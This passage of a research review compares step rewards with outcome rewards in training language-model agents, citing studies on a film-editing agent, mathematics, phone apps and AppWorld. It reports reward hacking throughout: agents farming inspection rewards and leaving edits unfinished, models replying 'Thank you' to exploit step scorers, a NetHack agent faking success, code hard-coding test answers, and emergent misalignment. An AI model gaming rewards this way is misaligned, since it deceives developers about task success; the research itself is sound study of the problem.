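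In another experiment, Liu and colleagues rewarded models for solving mathematics problems and for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Both rewards applied to whole answers rather than steps, but the results show how an easy reward can take over early in training. The smallest model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 updates, while its correctness score fell. With GDPO, correctness recovered and kept improving, but with GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 updates.

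Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how often a larger model's answers ran too long. Only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. For GRPO, this may be partly because the model gets every answer in a group wrong on many problems. The rewards in that group then differ only because of length, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight on length.

Liu and colleagues got better results when they gave the length reward only for correct answers. On a hard competition test, the larger model trained with GDPO got 57.7 percent right, compared with 53.1 percent when short wrong answers also earned the reward. However, about 12 percent of its answers were too long, up from 0.2 percent. Before training, the model scored 55.4 percent, so the unconditional length reward may have reduced accuracy, but showing this would require a comparison with a model trained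 on correctness alone.

The same rule would help the film editor. If the agent were rewarded for inspections only when it finished the edit, it would get nothing for spending the whole episode inspecting. But an agent that always fails would also get no step rewards, and helping such an agent is the main reason to have them.

### Step credit without step rewards

Whether developers need step rewards depends partly on what outcome-only training already teaches an agent about individual steps. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that outcome-only training can provide some information about individual steps, even though it gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. This is because several attempts at a task often begin with the same words, and the updates from those attempts combine on the shared beginning.

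For example, suppose three of six attempts begin the same way and score 1, 0 and 0, while the other three score 0.5 each. The whole group averages 0.42, but the attempts with the shared beginning average 0.33. The net effect on that beginning is the same as if a step-level judge had scored it 0.33 and training had compared that score with 0.42. Its advantage is −0.22, counted three times because three attempts contain it. After the attempts diverge, each continuation gets credit from its own results.

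The proof assumes that training weights every token equally and makes one update per batch of attempts. Sullivan and Koller measured how often shared beginnings occur by training small language models on mathematics problems. With six attempts per problem, 12 of 6,700 groups of attempts had no shared beginning. With 36 attempts, none of 1,100 groups lacked one.

Those figures may overstate the hidden step credit. A group counts even if just two of its attempts share nothing but an opening phrase. In a long task, agents may take the same useful step in different words or at different times, and the method does not connect these instances. The overlap did grow during training, but that was because the model's attempts were becoming more alike.

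The hidden credit also contains no information beyond the outcomes. If every attempt fails, every shared beginning gets an advantage of zero, even if one attempt came close. An outside judge could recognise the near miss. Sullivan and Koller say their results call into question whether GRPO needs to be adapted to step-level rewards. That seems reasonable where the agent sometimes succeeds and its attempts overlap, but it is less convincing for hard tasks where every attempt fails.

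Outcome-only training doesn't add a competing goal, because its credit comes from outcomes, but it can still miss the best policy. In the example with six attempts, training makes the beginning of the best attempt less likely. Sullivan and Koller built a small test of this problem, in which a language model chose left or right four times. One path earned a reward of 1, paths that started the same way but then left it received a penalty, and all the others earned 0.7.

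Sullivan and Koller ran six versions of the test. In the last 50 of 250 updates, ordinary GRPO chose the best path between 0 and 40 percent of the time, depending on the version. When they divided each update by the number of attempts that shared the beginning, the range was 36 to 75 percent. In one version, models trained with ordinary GRPO found the best path early on but later stopped choosing it. Sullivan and Koller deliberately made the test difficult for GRPO, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Still, step rewards are not necessarily the cause when an agent trained with them settles on a poor routine.

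### How early rewards narrow exploration

An agent can learn only from what it tries. At the start of training, a difficult edit may succeed so rarely that nearly all the differences between attempts come from the step scores. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success, and there are four attempts per group, the chance that a group contains any success is

$$1 - 0.95^4 \approx 0.19$$

In the other 81 percent of groups, the outcome advantage is zero for every attempt. If the step scores have any positive weight, the update then favours the failed attempts with higher step scores.

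What happens next depends on whether the step helps the agent edit or replaces editing. If inspecting footage makes the edit more likely to succeed, and the success rate rises to 20 percent, 59 percent of groups will contain a success and the outcome reward can become the main influence on what the agent learns. If the agent learns to inspect instead of editing, and the success rate falls to 1 percent, only 4 percent of groups will contain a success. The agent then gets less and less evidence that editing leads to reward, and it edits even less as its preference for inspection grows.

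This can happen even when the best policy under the combined reward is the intended one. At 0.05 per inspection, a skilled agent earns 1.5 by editing and 1 by inspecting throughout. But a beginner that succeeds only one time in five earns an average of 0.7 by editing, with 0.2 from the edit and 0.5 from its spare inspections, so it does better to inspect throughout. It would have to practise editing for a while, at a lower reward, before editing became the better choice.

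*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step scores, under standard assumptions about data coverage. Roughly, the data must include enough of the behaviour that a good policy would need, and an agent that almost never edits doesn't supply such data. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that step scores are always necessary, but it is of little help once an agent has stopped exploring.

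Knox lists gradually reducing the step reward to zero as another way to protect the goal. Once the step reward is gone, only the outcome is rewarded, so the original best policy is best again. But the agent still starts from the behaviour it learned earlier. If it still edits sometimes, it can discover that editing leads to more reward, whereas an agent that only inspects may never do so. Reducing the step reward early enough, or encouraging varied attempts, therefore matters as much as reducing it at all.

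Developers can get some idea of which problem they have by comparing the agent with one trained on outcomes alone, scoring both on the combined reward. If the agent trained with step rewards does worse on the edit but earns a higher combined total, the reward favours the wrong behaviour. If its total is also lower, training failed to find a better policy under the same reward. In the editing example, when each inspection earns 0.15, an agent that only inspects earns 3 against the editor's 2.5, so the problem is the reward. At 0.05 per inspection, it earns 1 against 1.5, so the problem is training. The comparison is only approximate when training normalises the rewards separately, because the agent is then not maximising a single fixed total.

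## Do step rewards worsen results in trained language models?

Step rewards can make a trained model worse, and the film-editing agent is the clearest example. Zhao and colleagues trained several versions of it, some with step rewards and some without, from the same 9-billion-parameter model on the same 716 tasks, so the comparison is unusually direct. Other teams, however, have trained better agents by adding step rewards, and one team argues that agents can do very well without them.

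### What happened to the film editor

The tasks came from 49 films and their released trailers, and each covered one of four stages of editing. In Content Selection, the agent picks which shots to use. In Narrative Sequencing, it puts shuffled shots in order. In Rough Cut, it decides where each shot starts and ends, and in Fine Cut, it adds sound and transitions. Zhao and colleagues tested every agent four times on 81 tasks from six films kept out of training. The table shows the average scores, out of a maximum of 1.

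| Training | Content Selection | Narrative Sequencing | Rough Cut | Fine Cut | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.657 | 0.303 | 0.205 | 0.152 | 0.284 |
| Outcome reward only | 0.821 | 0.500 | 0.356 | 0.201 | 0.413 |
| Constant step reward added | 0.482 | about 0.46 | 0.276 | 0.239 | 0.334 |
| Step reward added, then phased out | 0.804 | 0.552 | 0.348 | 0.293 | 0.447 |

(The approximate figure follows from the others in its row.)

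The constant step reward hurt some types of task more than others. On Content Selection, the agent did worse than it had before any training. It scored 0.482, almost the same as the 0.478 it would have scored by choosing every shot on offer. Content Selection has only 14 test tasks, but it accounts for about three-quarters of the net drop in the overall score compared with outcome-only training. Rough Cut also got clearly worse. Only Fine Cut improved, from 0.201 to 0.239.

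The agents also behaved very differently. In the next table, self-correction is the share of turns in which the agent explicitly flagged a correction to its own work, whether or not the correction was right.

| Training | Unfinished attempts | Turns | Tool calls | Self-correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 41.7 | 61.4 | 17.7% |
| Outcome reward only | 0.3% | 45.1 | 52.2 | 19.0% |
| Constant step reward added | 44.1% | 82.4 | 165.8 | 24.8% |
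| Step reward added, then phased out | 6.2% | 56.9 | 99.5 | 36.0% |

The agent with the constant step reward made more than three times as many tool calls as the outcome-only agent. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before making an edit. Much of its poor performance may therefore have come from making no edit rather than making bad ones. If every unfinished attempt scored zero, the finished ones averaged about 0.60, compared with 0.413 for the outcome-only agent, although the agent may have finished mainly the easier tasks.

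After update 30, the step scores kept rising while the outcome scores fell, which suggests that the step reward itself favoured the wrong behaviour.

Phasing out the step reward midway through training avoided most of the problem. The agent trained this way finished far more of its attempts. Its advantage over the outcome-only agent was 0.034, of which 0.030 came from the Fine Cut stage. On the other three stages together, the two agents were about level (0.568 and 0.559).

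The agent whose step rewards were phased out corrected itself most often, even though it received no step rewards for the last 20 updates. It also wrote the most reasoning per turn. These habits may have helped with Fine Cut, but the experiment cannot show this because the agents differed in many other ways.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase out the reward after watching the constant-reward run go wrong, so the result shows what a well-timed phase-out can achieve. A developer who had to guess the timing might get worse results. Using a smaller constant weight or stopping the original run earlier might also have worked.

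The study covers one model and one kind of work. Testing each agent four times averages out chance differences between tests, but not between training runs. The scores for Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing are more trustworthy than those for Fine Cut, because they come from fixed rules that compare the agent's answer with the real trailer, while the Fine Cut scores come only from AI judges. The evidence that the constant reward did harm is therefore more solid than the evidence that phasing it out beat outcome-only training. Different models judged the steps and the finished edits, but both belonged to Google's Gemini family and may have had similar biases.

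Another form of more detailed feedback also did poorly. Zhao and colleagues trained an agent to imitate, word by word, a copy of the original model that had received suggestions for every turn. The trained agent averaged only 12 turns per attempt and scored 0.044.

### How models exploit step scores

Adding up step scores can make training collapse quickly. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trained a process reward model on human judgements of whether each step in a mathematics solution was correct, then used its scores to train language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Suppose a solution has four steps that score 0.9, 0.8, −0.5 and 0.6, and the third contains a mistake. The sums are 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. Before training subtracts a baseline, every step gets positive credit, including the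 mistake, and the model could earn more by adding another step with a positive score.

In the experiment, general thoughts about a problem scored well, while attempts to solve it risked a penalty, so the model learned to produce the thoughts and skip the solution. Training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 percent before training to about 30 percent. Training also collapsed when a tenth of the problems came with a reward for the correct final answer.

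Cheng and colleagues fixed this by letting the worst step determine the credit. If step $w$ has the lowest score, the credit for step $t$ is

$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w \end{cases}$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $n$ is the number of steps. In the example, the first three steps now get −0.5 and the last gets 0. Adding pleasant steps earns nothing.

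This version trained well for a while, but with step scores alone it broke down too. At around update 270, the number of correct answers fell sharply while the step scores rose. The model had started to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The reward model scores each step with no information about whether more steps will follow, so a polite phrase can score well because it contains no mathematical errors. In another version, the baseline penalised solutions with many steps, and the model learned to put the whole solution into one very long step.

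Rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the problems kept the worst-step version stable, but this protection failed when Cheng and colleagues doubled the step rewards. The model began to write long, repetitive answers that the automatic checker still marked as correct, and training collapsed within five updates.

Agents can exploit step scores in the same way. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, Choudhury (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to do household chores in a text game, such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. A second model scored each step by predicting how likely the action was to lead to success. In one run, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 percent after 400 updates while the step score continued to rise. Choudhury also trained several scoring models on different parts of the data, hoping they would disagree when something went wrong, but all their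 scores rose.

Retraining the scoring model on the agent's latest attempts worked better. Success on unfamiliar games rose from 64.9 to 88.1 percent over three rounds of retraining. Step scores can help produce a capable agent, but only a comparison with outcome-only training could show whether they were necessary.

Rewards for the length of an answer are even easier to exploit. In *Chart-RVR*, Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2025) trained small models to answer questions about charts and rewarded them for explanations of a suitable length. Some models added blank lines or repeated the same step to reach that length, which could ruin the rest of training. They solved the problem by giving half the reward for a moderately long explanation, so that the models could lengthen their answers gradually, and no reward for an answer with more than five line breaks in a row. This reward applied to the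 whole answer, so it is similar to a step-level reward but not an example of one.

In an older experiment, two rewards together caused a problem that neither caused alone. In 2023, Klissarov and colleagues tested their method, *Motif*, on the dungeon game NetHack. They rewarded an agent for events that a language model rated as promising, and also for finding a character called the Oracle. The agent learned to eat a monster that causes hallucinations, then wait near another monster until the hallucination made it look like the Oracle, which the game counted as success. Testing each reward separately is therefore not enough to show that they are safe together.

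### Step rewards that improve on outcome rewards

Several successful methods reward progress, so an agent cannot earn reward just by repeating itself. *ProgRM* (2025), a paper on agents that operate phone apps, trains a model to estimate how much of a task is complete and rewards each step for the change in that estimate. It gets training labels by comparing successful attempts at the same task and extracting the sequence of actions those attempts share. If booking a flight has four such actions and the agent has completed two, its progress is 0.5. Scrolling up and down leaves the estimate unchanged, so it earns nothing.

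On 150 test tasks in an app for how-to articles, agents trained this way succeeded 59.3 percent of the time, compared with 58.7 percent for an agent trained with a learned outcome model, a difference of one task. When the progress labels were based on milestones built into the test environment, the success rate was 62.0 percent, or five tasks more than the outcome-trained agent.

The outcome reward was also inaccurate. Its success labels were correct only 71 percent of the time, compared with 89 and 98 percent for the two progress models. The comparison therefore shows that an accurate progress score can beat an inaccurate outcome score, but it is much weaker evidence about step rewards where developers can check the outcome reliably.

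*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents* (Zheng, Mo and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because its outcome reward used the actual result. The method uses a language model to extract milestones, such as tapping the search button, from the agent's successful attempts, and updates them when the agent finds a better route. The agent must reach the milestones in order. The table shows the percentage of tasks that agents completed on AndroidWorld, where they trained, and on a second benchmark that tested whether their skills transferred.

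| Training | AndroidWorld, 3B model | AndroidWorld, 7B model | MobileMiniWob++, 3B model | MobileMiniWob++, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 | 32.8 | 52.1 | 57.6 |
| Outcome reward | 26.7 | 39.7 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| Ordinary process reward | 27.5 | 36.2 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| Milestone reward | 31.0 | 44.0 | 57.6 | 61.1 |

The milestone reward did best in all four columns, while the ordinary process reward beat the outcome reward in only two. Outcome-only training can also make a model worse, as it did with the larger model on the second benchmark, where performance fell from 57.6 to 51.1 percent.

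Zheng and colleagues emphasise the hardest AndroidWorld tasks, where success was 14.3 percent before training, 9.5 percent with the outcome reward and 19.0 percent with milestones. These percentages match three, two and four tasks out of 21, so they are too uncertain to support much. The overall gain is more convincing, especially since milestones also helped in a household game and in a shopping task, where success was 57.0 percent with milestones and 50.0 percent with the outcome reward.

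The milestone method also rewards steps differently in successful and failed attempts. This makes it a mild form of gating, in which the final result determines which step rewards count. In a successful attempt, only the steps that reach a milestone earn extra reward. In a failed attempt, every step earns a base reward equal to the share of milestones reached, and steps that reach a milestone also earn a bonus. An attempt that fails after reaching two of four milestones therefore earns at least 0.5 on each step.

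Both parts of this rule seem to matter. When Zheng and colleagues gave the base reward to successful attempts as well, performance fell. When they removed it from failed attempts, performance fell more than with any other change they tried. This supports the worry that a strict gate, which rewards steps only in successful attempts, would lose much of the benefit.

Step rewards also helped in mathematics once Cheng and colleagues stopped summing them. Starting from the same model, they got an average accuracy of 48.3 percent by rewarding correct answers to every problem, 49.3 percent with step scores alone, and 53.3 percent with step scores plus rewards for correct answers to a tenth of the problems. The training runs with step scores also needed only about 30 percent as many updates to reach a given accuracy as the run without them.

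Nearly all of the five-point gain came from one benchmark of 40 competition problems, where accuracy was 82.5 percent compared with 60 percent for the outcome-only model. The combination also scored 3.8 and 2.7 points higher with two other starting models, where the gains were spread more evenly. The researchers reported the best saved version of each model, so these figures show what step scores can achieve if a developer stops training at the right time.

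Sinha's team also found that rewarding the reasoning process helped. Adding a reward for explanations that resembled reference explanations increased accuracy on all six chart benchmarks. Accuracy on one of them, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose from 63.9 to 77.6 percent. A much larger model was given the correct answers and wrote the reference explanations, so the reward partly taught the small model to imitate a stronger one.

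Another option is to use step scores to choose among an agent's possible actions while it works, without changing its training. *AgentPRM* (2025), a different method from Choudhury's of the same name, reports better results from doing this and mentions training stronger agents as a future use. Choosing among actions is probably safer than training on the scores, because the agent's policy does not change and so cannot learn to exploit the scoring model's mistakes. But a scorer that works well for choosing actions may fail when an agent trains on its scores for hundreds of updates.

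### The case for outcome rewards alone

Step scores can still guide training when every attempt at a task fails and the outcome reward gives no signal. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that updates the model using only step scores in such cases. The step scores therefore have the most influence when there are no differences in outcome to correct them.

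Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that developers should make more attempts instead. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that a group of $n$ attempts contains both a success and a failure is

$$P = 1 - p^n - (1 - p)^n$$

If an agent succeeds at a hard task 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34 percent in a group of 8 attempts and 81 percent in a group of 32. With the same reward, the agent has a success to learn from more than twice as often in the larger group.

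A 14-billion-parameter model was trained on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes code to operate simulated everyday apps and hidden tests check the result. The model made 32 attempts at each task in every update, and an attempt earned a reward only if it passed all the tests. Success rose from 32.4 to 83.2 percent on the standard test tasks and from 19.7 to 66.1 percent on a harder set that included unfamiliar apps. In February 2026 the agent topped the benchmark's public leaderboard.

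Pu and colleagues then retrained the model with one change at a time. Using groups of 8 attempts lowered performance by 16.4 percentage points, although that agent also had only a quarter as many attempts to learn from. Reusing each batch of attempts for two updates lowered it by 17.4 points, because by the second update the agent was learning from slightly outdated behaviour. Dropping the hardest tasks, as other researchers had recommended, lowered it by 6 points. Giving partial credit for passing some of the tests lowered it by only 1.8 points, which could easily be chance with one run per variant.

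This is strong evidence that outcome rewards can train an agent to do tasks that take dozens of turns. It is weaker evidence that step rewards would have added nothing, because the experiment gave partial credit for the final result and did not score individual steps. The full run also used about 259,000 attempts, which would be hard to reach if each attempt involved editing video or if a person had to judge the result.

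The same approach worked for repairing real software, raising the share of problems solved from 31.3 to 47.9 percent. Pu and colleagues started with the same 9-billion-parameter model that Zhao's team used for film editing. They gave a score of −0.2 when the agent crashed, ran out of time or produced nothing to test, and 0 for an incorrect repair. A similar penalty might have made the film-editing agent more likely to finish, though nobody appears to have tried it alongside a constant step reward.

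### Outcome rewards can also remove useful steps

An outcome reward gives a model no reason to keep a step that does not affect its score, even if people value that step. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, found this when they trained models at Meta to decide whether online content broke the rules. When the models were rewarded for correct verdicts, their explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became little more than "True" or "False".

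The shorter explanations seemed to contain fewer factual errors, but largely because they made fewer claims. They would be less useful to a moderator who needs to explain a decision to a user, even if the verdicts were equally accurate.

To bring the explanations back, the team added a reward for a suitable length and another for meeting a rubric, with criteria such as whether the model had compared two profile pictures correctly. They measured the verdicts with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the model catches more violations and raises fewer false alarms. For one model, F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.54 with the length reward and to 0.60 when the rubric reward was added. For another, the length reward made no difference, and adding the rubric reward raised F1 from 0.49 to 0.61. The uncertainty ranges for the first and last scores overlap for both models, but the gains are large enough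 to suggest that better reasoning also improved the verdicts.

Liu and colleagues showed that developers may need to reward the process if they care about more than the final answer. The rubric produced one score for the whole explanation, so they did not show that scoring each step separately would work.

By contrast, the film-editing model went from viewing 32 frames per attempt to 84 when trained with the outcome reward alone, although it received no separate reward for viewing them. A moderation model can guess a verdict without writing an explanation, but a film-editing model that has not seen the footage will usually choose worse shots. Outcome training therefore tends to strengthen steps that improve the score and can remove the others.

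### When does each result appear?

The experiments suggest that several conditions determine whether step rewards help or harm, but most of the evidence comes from comparing studies that used different models and tasks.

The most important factor is probably whether the agent can keep collecting the step reward without getting closer to finishing. An agent that must reach milestones in a set order has much less opportunity to do this than one whose every turn is scored by a judge. Zheng's team normally reduced the milestone reward during training, but performance did not fall when they kept it constant. Phasing out a step reward may therefore be essential when a judge can reward the same behaviour repeatedly, but unnecessary with a good set of milestones.

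Step rewards also seem more useful when an attempt contains a mixture of good and bad steps. Zhao and colleagues measured this with

$$\frac{2\min(n_+, n_-)}{n_+ + n_-}$$

where $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of turns that the AI judge rated good and bad. The result is 0 if all the rated turns are of one kind and 1 if there are equal numbers of both. It averaged 0.65 for Fine Cut and between 0.30 and 0.39 for the other stages. That mixture could explain why Fine Cut was the only stage that gained from the constant step reward. But Fine Cut attempts were also much longer, and AI judges scored the results, so four stages are too few to identify the cause.

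Outcome rewards are most likely to be enough when attempts take few resources, the final check is reliable and the agent sometimes succeeds. AppWorld met all three conditions. More attempts might help less on Fine Cut, where attempts usually differ in score already because finished edits receive a range of scores rather than a pass or fail. The harder problem there is working out which of the many turns caused the difference.

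One experiment could test several of these explanations. Researchers could train the film editor with either 8 or 32 attempts per task, and at each setting compare no step reward, a reward for every good turn, and a reward given only once per milestone. If the editor did equally well under all three with 32 attempts, step rewards would mainly be a way to reduce the number of attempts needed. If it still left edits unfinished when rewarded for every good turn, even with 32 attempts, more exploration would not be a substitute for a better reward.

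## Which human mechanisms have a counterpart in trained agents?

The film-editing agent that used up its budget on footage looks a little like the children who neglected the mathematics games that earned no credit, but the causes may differ. A human mechanism can work in an agent only if the agent has what the mechanism acts on, such as limited time, knowledge of an offer or beliefs about its own interests. Agents clearly have limited time, but it is much less clear that they have the other two.

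### Limited turns and limited time

Effort substitution requires only limited resources and a tendency to do more of what is rewarded. An agent has a limited number of turns and can read and write a limited amount of text, and training leads it to do more of what is rewarded. The arithmetic of the turn-budget example applies to both people and agents, so effort substitution has the same cause in both. The film editor's behaviour fits this explanation well, since the agent with the constant step reward often ran out of budget before it finished an edit.

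People can shift their effort back when a reward stops. The children in Greene's classrooms chose their games each day and returned to the neglected ones when the credit stopped. A trained agent, by contrast, divides its turns according to past updates, so the division stays the same until further training changes it.

Extra time might let a worker fit in the unrewarded task, but it may not help an agent that can earn another inspection reward on every extra turn. A better test than adding turns would be to reserve the last part of the budget for editing and switch off the inspection tools. If the edits recovered, the agent could still edit and had been using its turns elsewhere. If they did not, training had probably damaged its ability to edit. The economists' model of effort has no equivalent of this damage, which can happen because one network controls both behaviours, so an update that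 strengthens inspection can weaken editing even when there are turns to spare.

### Training on without the reward

Extinction cannot happen in a deployed model with fixed weights, so the place to look for it is in further training without the reward.

In *Value Internalization*, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024) trained a small agent in a simulated grid of 25 squares. A simulated caregiver gave the agent a reward of 0.4 whenever it reached a green square, and each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045. After 6,000 episodes the caregiver left and training continued. The agent soon stopped reaching the square. This was extinction rather than crowding out, because only the caregiver's reward had ever made the trip worthwhile. Without it, moving still brought a penalty, so the best policy was to stay put.

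A second version of the agent also learned to predict the caregiver's rewards, and it trained on those predictions after the caregiver left. It kept reaching the square as often as an agent whose caregiver had stayed. When the researchers gave the predictor only a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose, but it reached the square less often and learned to travel in loops. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner offer this as a model of how children take on their parents' values. In this model, a behaviour can outlast its reward only because the researchers built in a substitute.

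The film editor had no substitute reward, yet it still viewed far more footage than the outcome-only agent 20 updates after the step reward ended. This doesn't show that the agent had come to value inspection. Unlike the grid agent, it received no penalty for an extra inspection unless it ran out of budget, so the outcome reward may have had little reason to remove the habit. If every attempt in a group contains about the same amount of inspection, differences in score don't depend on it and training doesn't change it. The inspections may also have improved the edits, in which case the outcome reward was reinforcing them, or 20 updates may have been too few to see a decline. A longer run with a small penalty for each tool call would help separate these possibilities, because inspections should then persist only if they are useful.

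A behaviour can also seem to have gone when it has not. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes, which also makes models give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. After that, it gave almost no bad answers to ordinary prompts, but when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 0.41 percent were bad, about ten times the rate on ordinary prompts. That is still a low rate, and training on example answers differs from training on rewards. But a developer who wants to know whether an agent has lost a habit should also test it on prompts that resemble those used when the habit formed.

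None of this explains how behaviour could fall *below* its original level. For people, one explanation is that the current reward compares badly with an earlier, better one. Some training methods have a fairly close equivalent, because they compare each attempt with a learned prediction of the reward instead of with other attempts. Suppose step rewards have brought the typical total to 3 and the prediction has settled there. When the step rewards stop, a good edit earns 1 and gets an advantage of −2, so training discourages it until the prediction falls to match. Many implementations recentre the advantages in each batch, which would remove most of this effect. The film editor's method avoids it by calculating a new average for every group. Fatigue has no counterpart from one attempt to the next, since a network does not tire.

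### Does an agent act for the sake of its reward?

The remaining human explanations assume that people know about the reward and have it in mind when they act. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that a trained agent generally won't. If an agent earns a reward for putting trash in a bin, training strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. It strengthens thoughts about the reward only if the agent had such thoughts and they helped produce the action.

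One objection is that developers keep the agents that score highest, which should favour agents that care about the score. Turner replies that this selects just as strongly for any trait that reliably accompanies a high score, such as wanting the trash in the bin. Evolution selected for reproductive success but did not produce people who mainly want it. Turner counts an agent as seeking reward only if it reliably prefers reward with the task unfinished to a finished task with no reward.

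If Turner is right, the distinction between reading for fun and reading for two dollars does not apply to agents. The film editor may have become an agent that inspects footage without wanting the points for it, and with no separate interest for the points to displace. But the essay covers a family of methods that adjust a policy directly from rewards, and Turner says that starting from a pretrained language model changes things in ways the essay doesn't analyse. That is a large gap, because such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards, graders and AI training. It could therefore have thoughts about the score from the start, which further training could strengthen.

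In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives a less reassuring account, though not as a direct reply, of agents that plan with learned estimates of how good each outcome would be. In this account, training keeps moving those estimates closer to the reward function, until the agent's motives match it so well that the agent exploits the function's mistakes. Byrnes accepts that motives and rewards can differ, as when many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, although taking it would be highly rewarding. The disagreement is therefore about how closely training makes an agent's motives match the reward function, and the answer may differ between types of agent.

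The film editor would neglect its edits under either explanation. To distinguish the two, its developers could tell the trained agent, without retraining it, that inspections no longer count towards its score. It should then inspect less if it was acting for the score, but carry on as before if inspecting was only a habit. The developers would also need to try a message about an unrelated scoring change, because a language model may treat any mention of inspections as a hint about what they want.

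### Offers and threats in a prompt

Signalling can affect an agent only if the agent knows about the offer of a reward and infers something from it. Ordinary training involves no such offer, but a developer can announce a reward in the prompt and so run something like the human experiments.

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested five models that are now fairly old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They asked each model to rate its motivation for a task from 0 to 100, to choose between two tasks and carry one out, and to do tasks that another model then graded. Some prompts began by promising a $1,000 reward for success. Others threatened punishment, appealed to guilt or called the effort pointless.

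The offer of money raised the models' reported motivation and made them more likely to choose the task that came with it. Its effect on the quality of their work varied by model. Telling them that the task was meaningless reliably made their answers shorter and worse. These results gave no sign that an offer puts models off while it stands, which the signalling theory says can happen when an employer misjudges a bonus. A direct test would be to ask the models how hard they expected the task to be, with and without the money, and to tell some of them that a lottery had decided who got the offer.

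These comparisons were between prompts with an offer and prompts without one. To test for the undermining effect, researchers would have to make an offer, withdraw it in the same conversation, and then let the model choose freely among tasks. A control conversation would contain the same tasks but no offer.

Even a clear drop would be difficult to interpret, because language models learn from human writing, including many stories about pay and textbook descriptions of Deci's puzzle experiments. A model could appear to lose interest after the money stops because those texts usually describe people doing so. The direction of the effect might depend on which texts the model was imitating. Most of the people in Murayama's survey wrongly expected paid players to play more in their free time, so a model that followed popular belief would do the opposite of one that followed the textbooks.

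It would also not be an effect of training, because a promise in a prompt doesn't change the network's weights or carry over to a new conversation. To show that rewards had changed the model itself, researchers would need to train it with the rewards, then test it in a new conversation that doesn't mention them. They could compare it with a copy trained on the same task without the rewards.

Nahum's experiments with threats come closest to testing the autonomy explanation. Threatening punishment raised reported motivation and made models more likely to choose the task. This is little evidence for or against a need for autonomy, because under cognitive evaluation theory pressure can work while it lasts. The training experiments by Zhao's, Cheng's and Choudhury's teams measured scores, success and behaviour, none of which would reveal such a need, so they provide no evidence that an agent can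 feel controlled by a reward. A model could work less after a bossy prompt, but this might be imitation again, or ordinary sensitivity to wording. Without independent evidence that the model needs to act by its own choice, the resemblance to the human mechanism would be superficial.

### Giving a model an outside reason

Self-attribution is the most interesting case, because a training technique with a similar logic already exists. In people, the idea is that a child who draws for a ribbon concludes that she wasn't drawing for fun. An agent would need some representation of what kind of agent it is, and training would have to revise that representation differently depending on whether something else explained the behaviour. (In work on learning from human feedback, Lang and colleagues use "overjustification" for something unrelated, an agent that pays a cost to make its good behaviour visible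 to evaluators who see only part of what it does.)

When developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on example answers, the examples may contain a trait they don't want. In a technique called inoculation prompting, they leave the answers unchanged but add an instruction to show that trait. When they later use the model without the instruction, it shows less of the trait than if they had trained it on the same answers with an ordinary prompt.

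Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Inoculation Prompting*, using school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. They trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these problems with different instructions, then gave the copies new questions and asked only for concise, helpful answers. The table shows how often each copy displayed one trait without the other.

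| Instruction during training | English in capitals | Spanish in ordinary letters |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| Always respond in Spanish | 75% | 0% |
| Always use capitals | 0% | 96% |

No training answer was in English, yet the copy trained with the Spanish instruction mostly answered in English, in capitals. When the test prompt did not ask for concise answers, only 35 percent of its answers were like this. The instruction seems to play the same role as the ribbon. It accounts for the Spanish, so the model stops using Spanish when the instruction is removed.

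The same method works on more serious traits. A model that learns to write insecure code often becomes hostile or deceptive in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause this and found that the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced it in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour, such as writing insecure code. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a similar method cut misaligned answers from about 7 percent to 0.2 or 0.3 percent in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

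Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, had the same idea independently and adopted the name that Tan suggested. They tested it on four problems:

- In coding, the example programs passed the test shown in the prompt by hard-coding its answer.
- In rating restaurant reviews, the examples always gave higher scores to reviews that mentioned the ambiance.
- In arithmetic, the examples praised users and agreed with them.
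- In online debate, the examples were persuasive but abusive.

In the coding experiment, a typical instruction told the model to write code that works only on the given test. Models trained with such an instruction cheated less and solved more problems than models trained on the same programs without it. With two of the four instructions, they did better than the original model, even though they were trained only on cheating solutions. Wichers and colleagues suggest that the models still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions.

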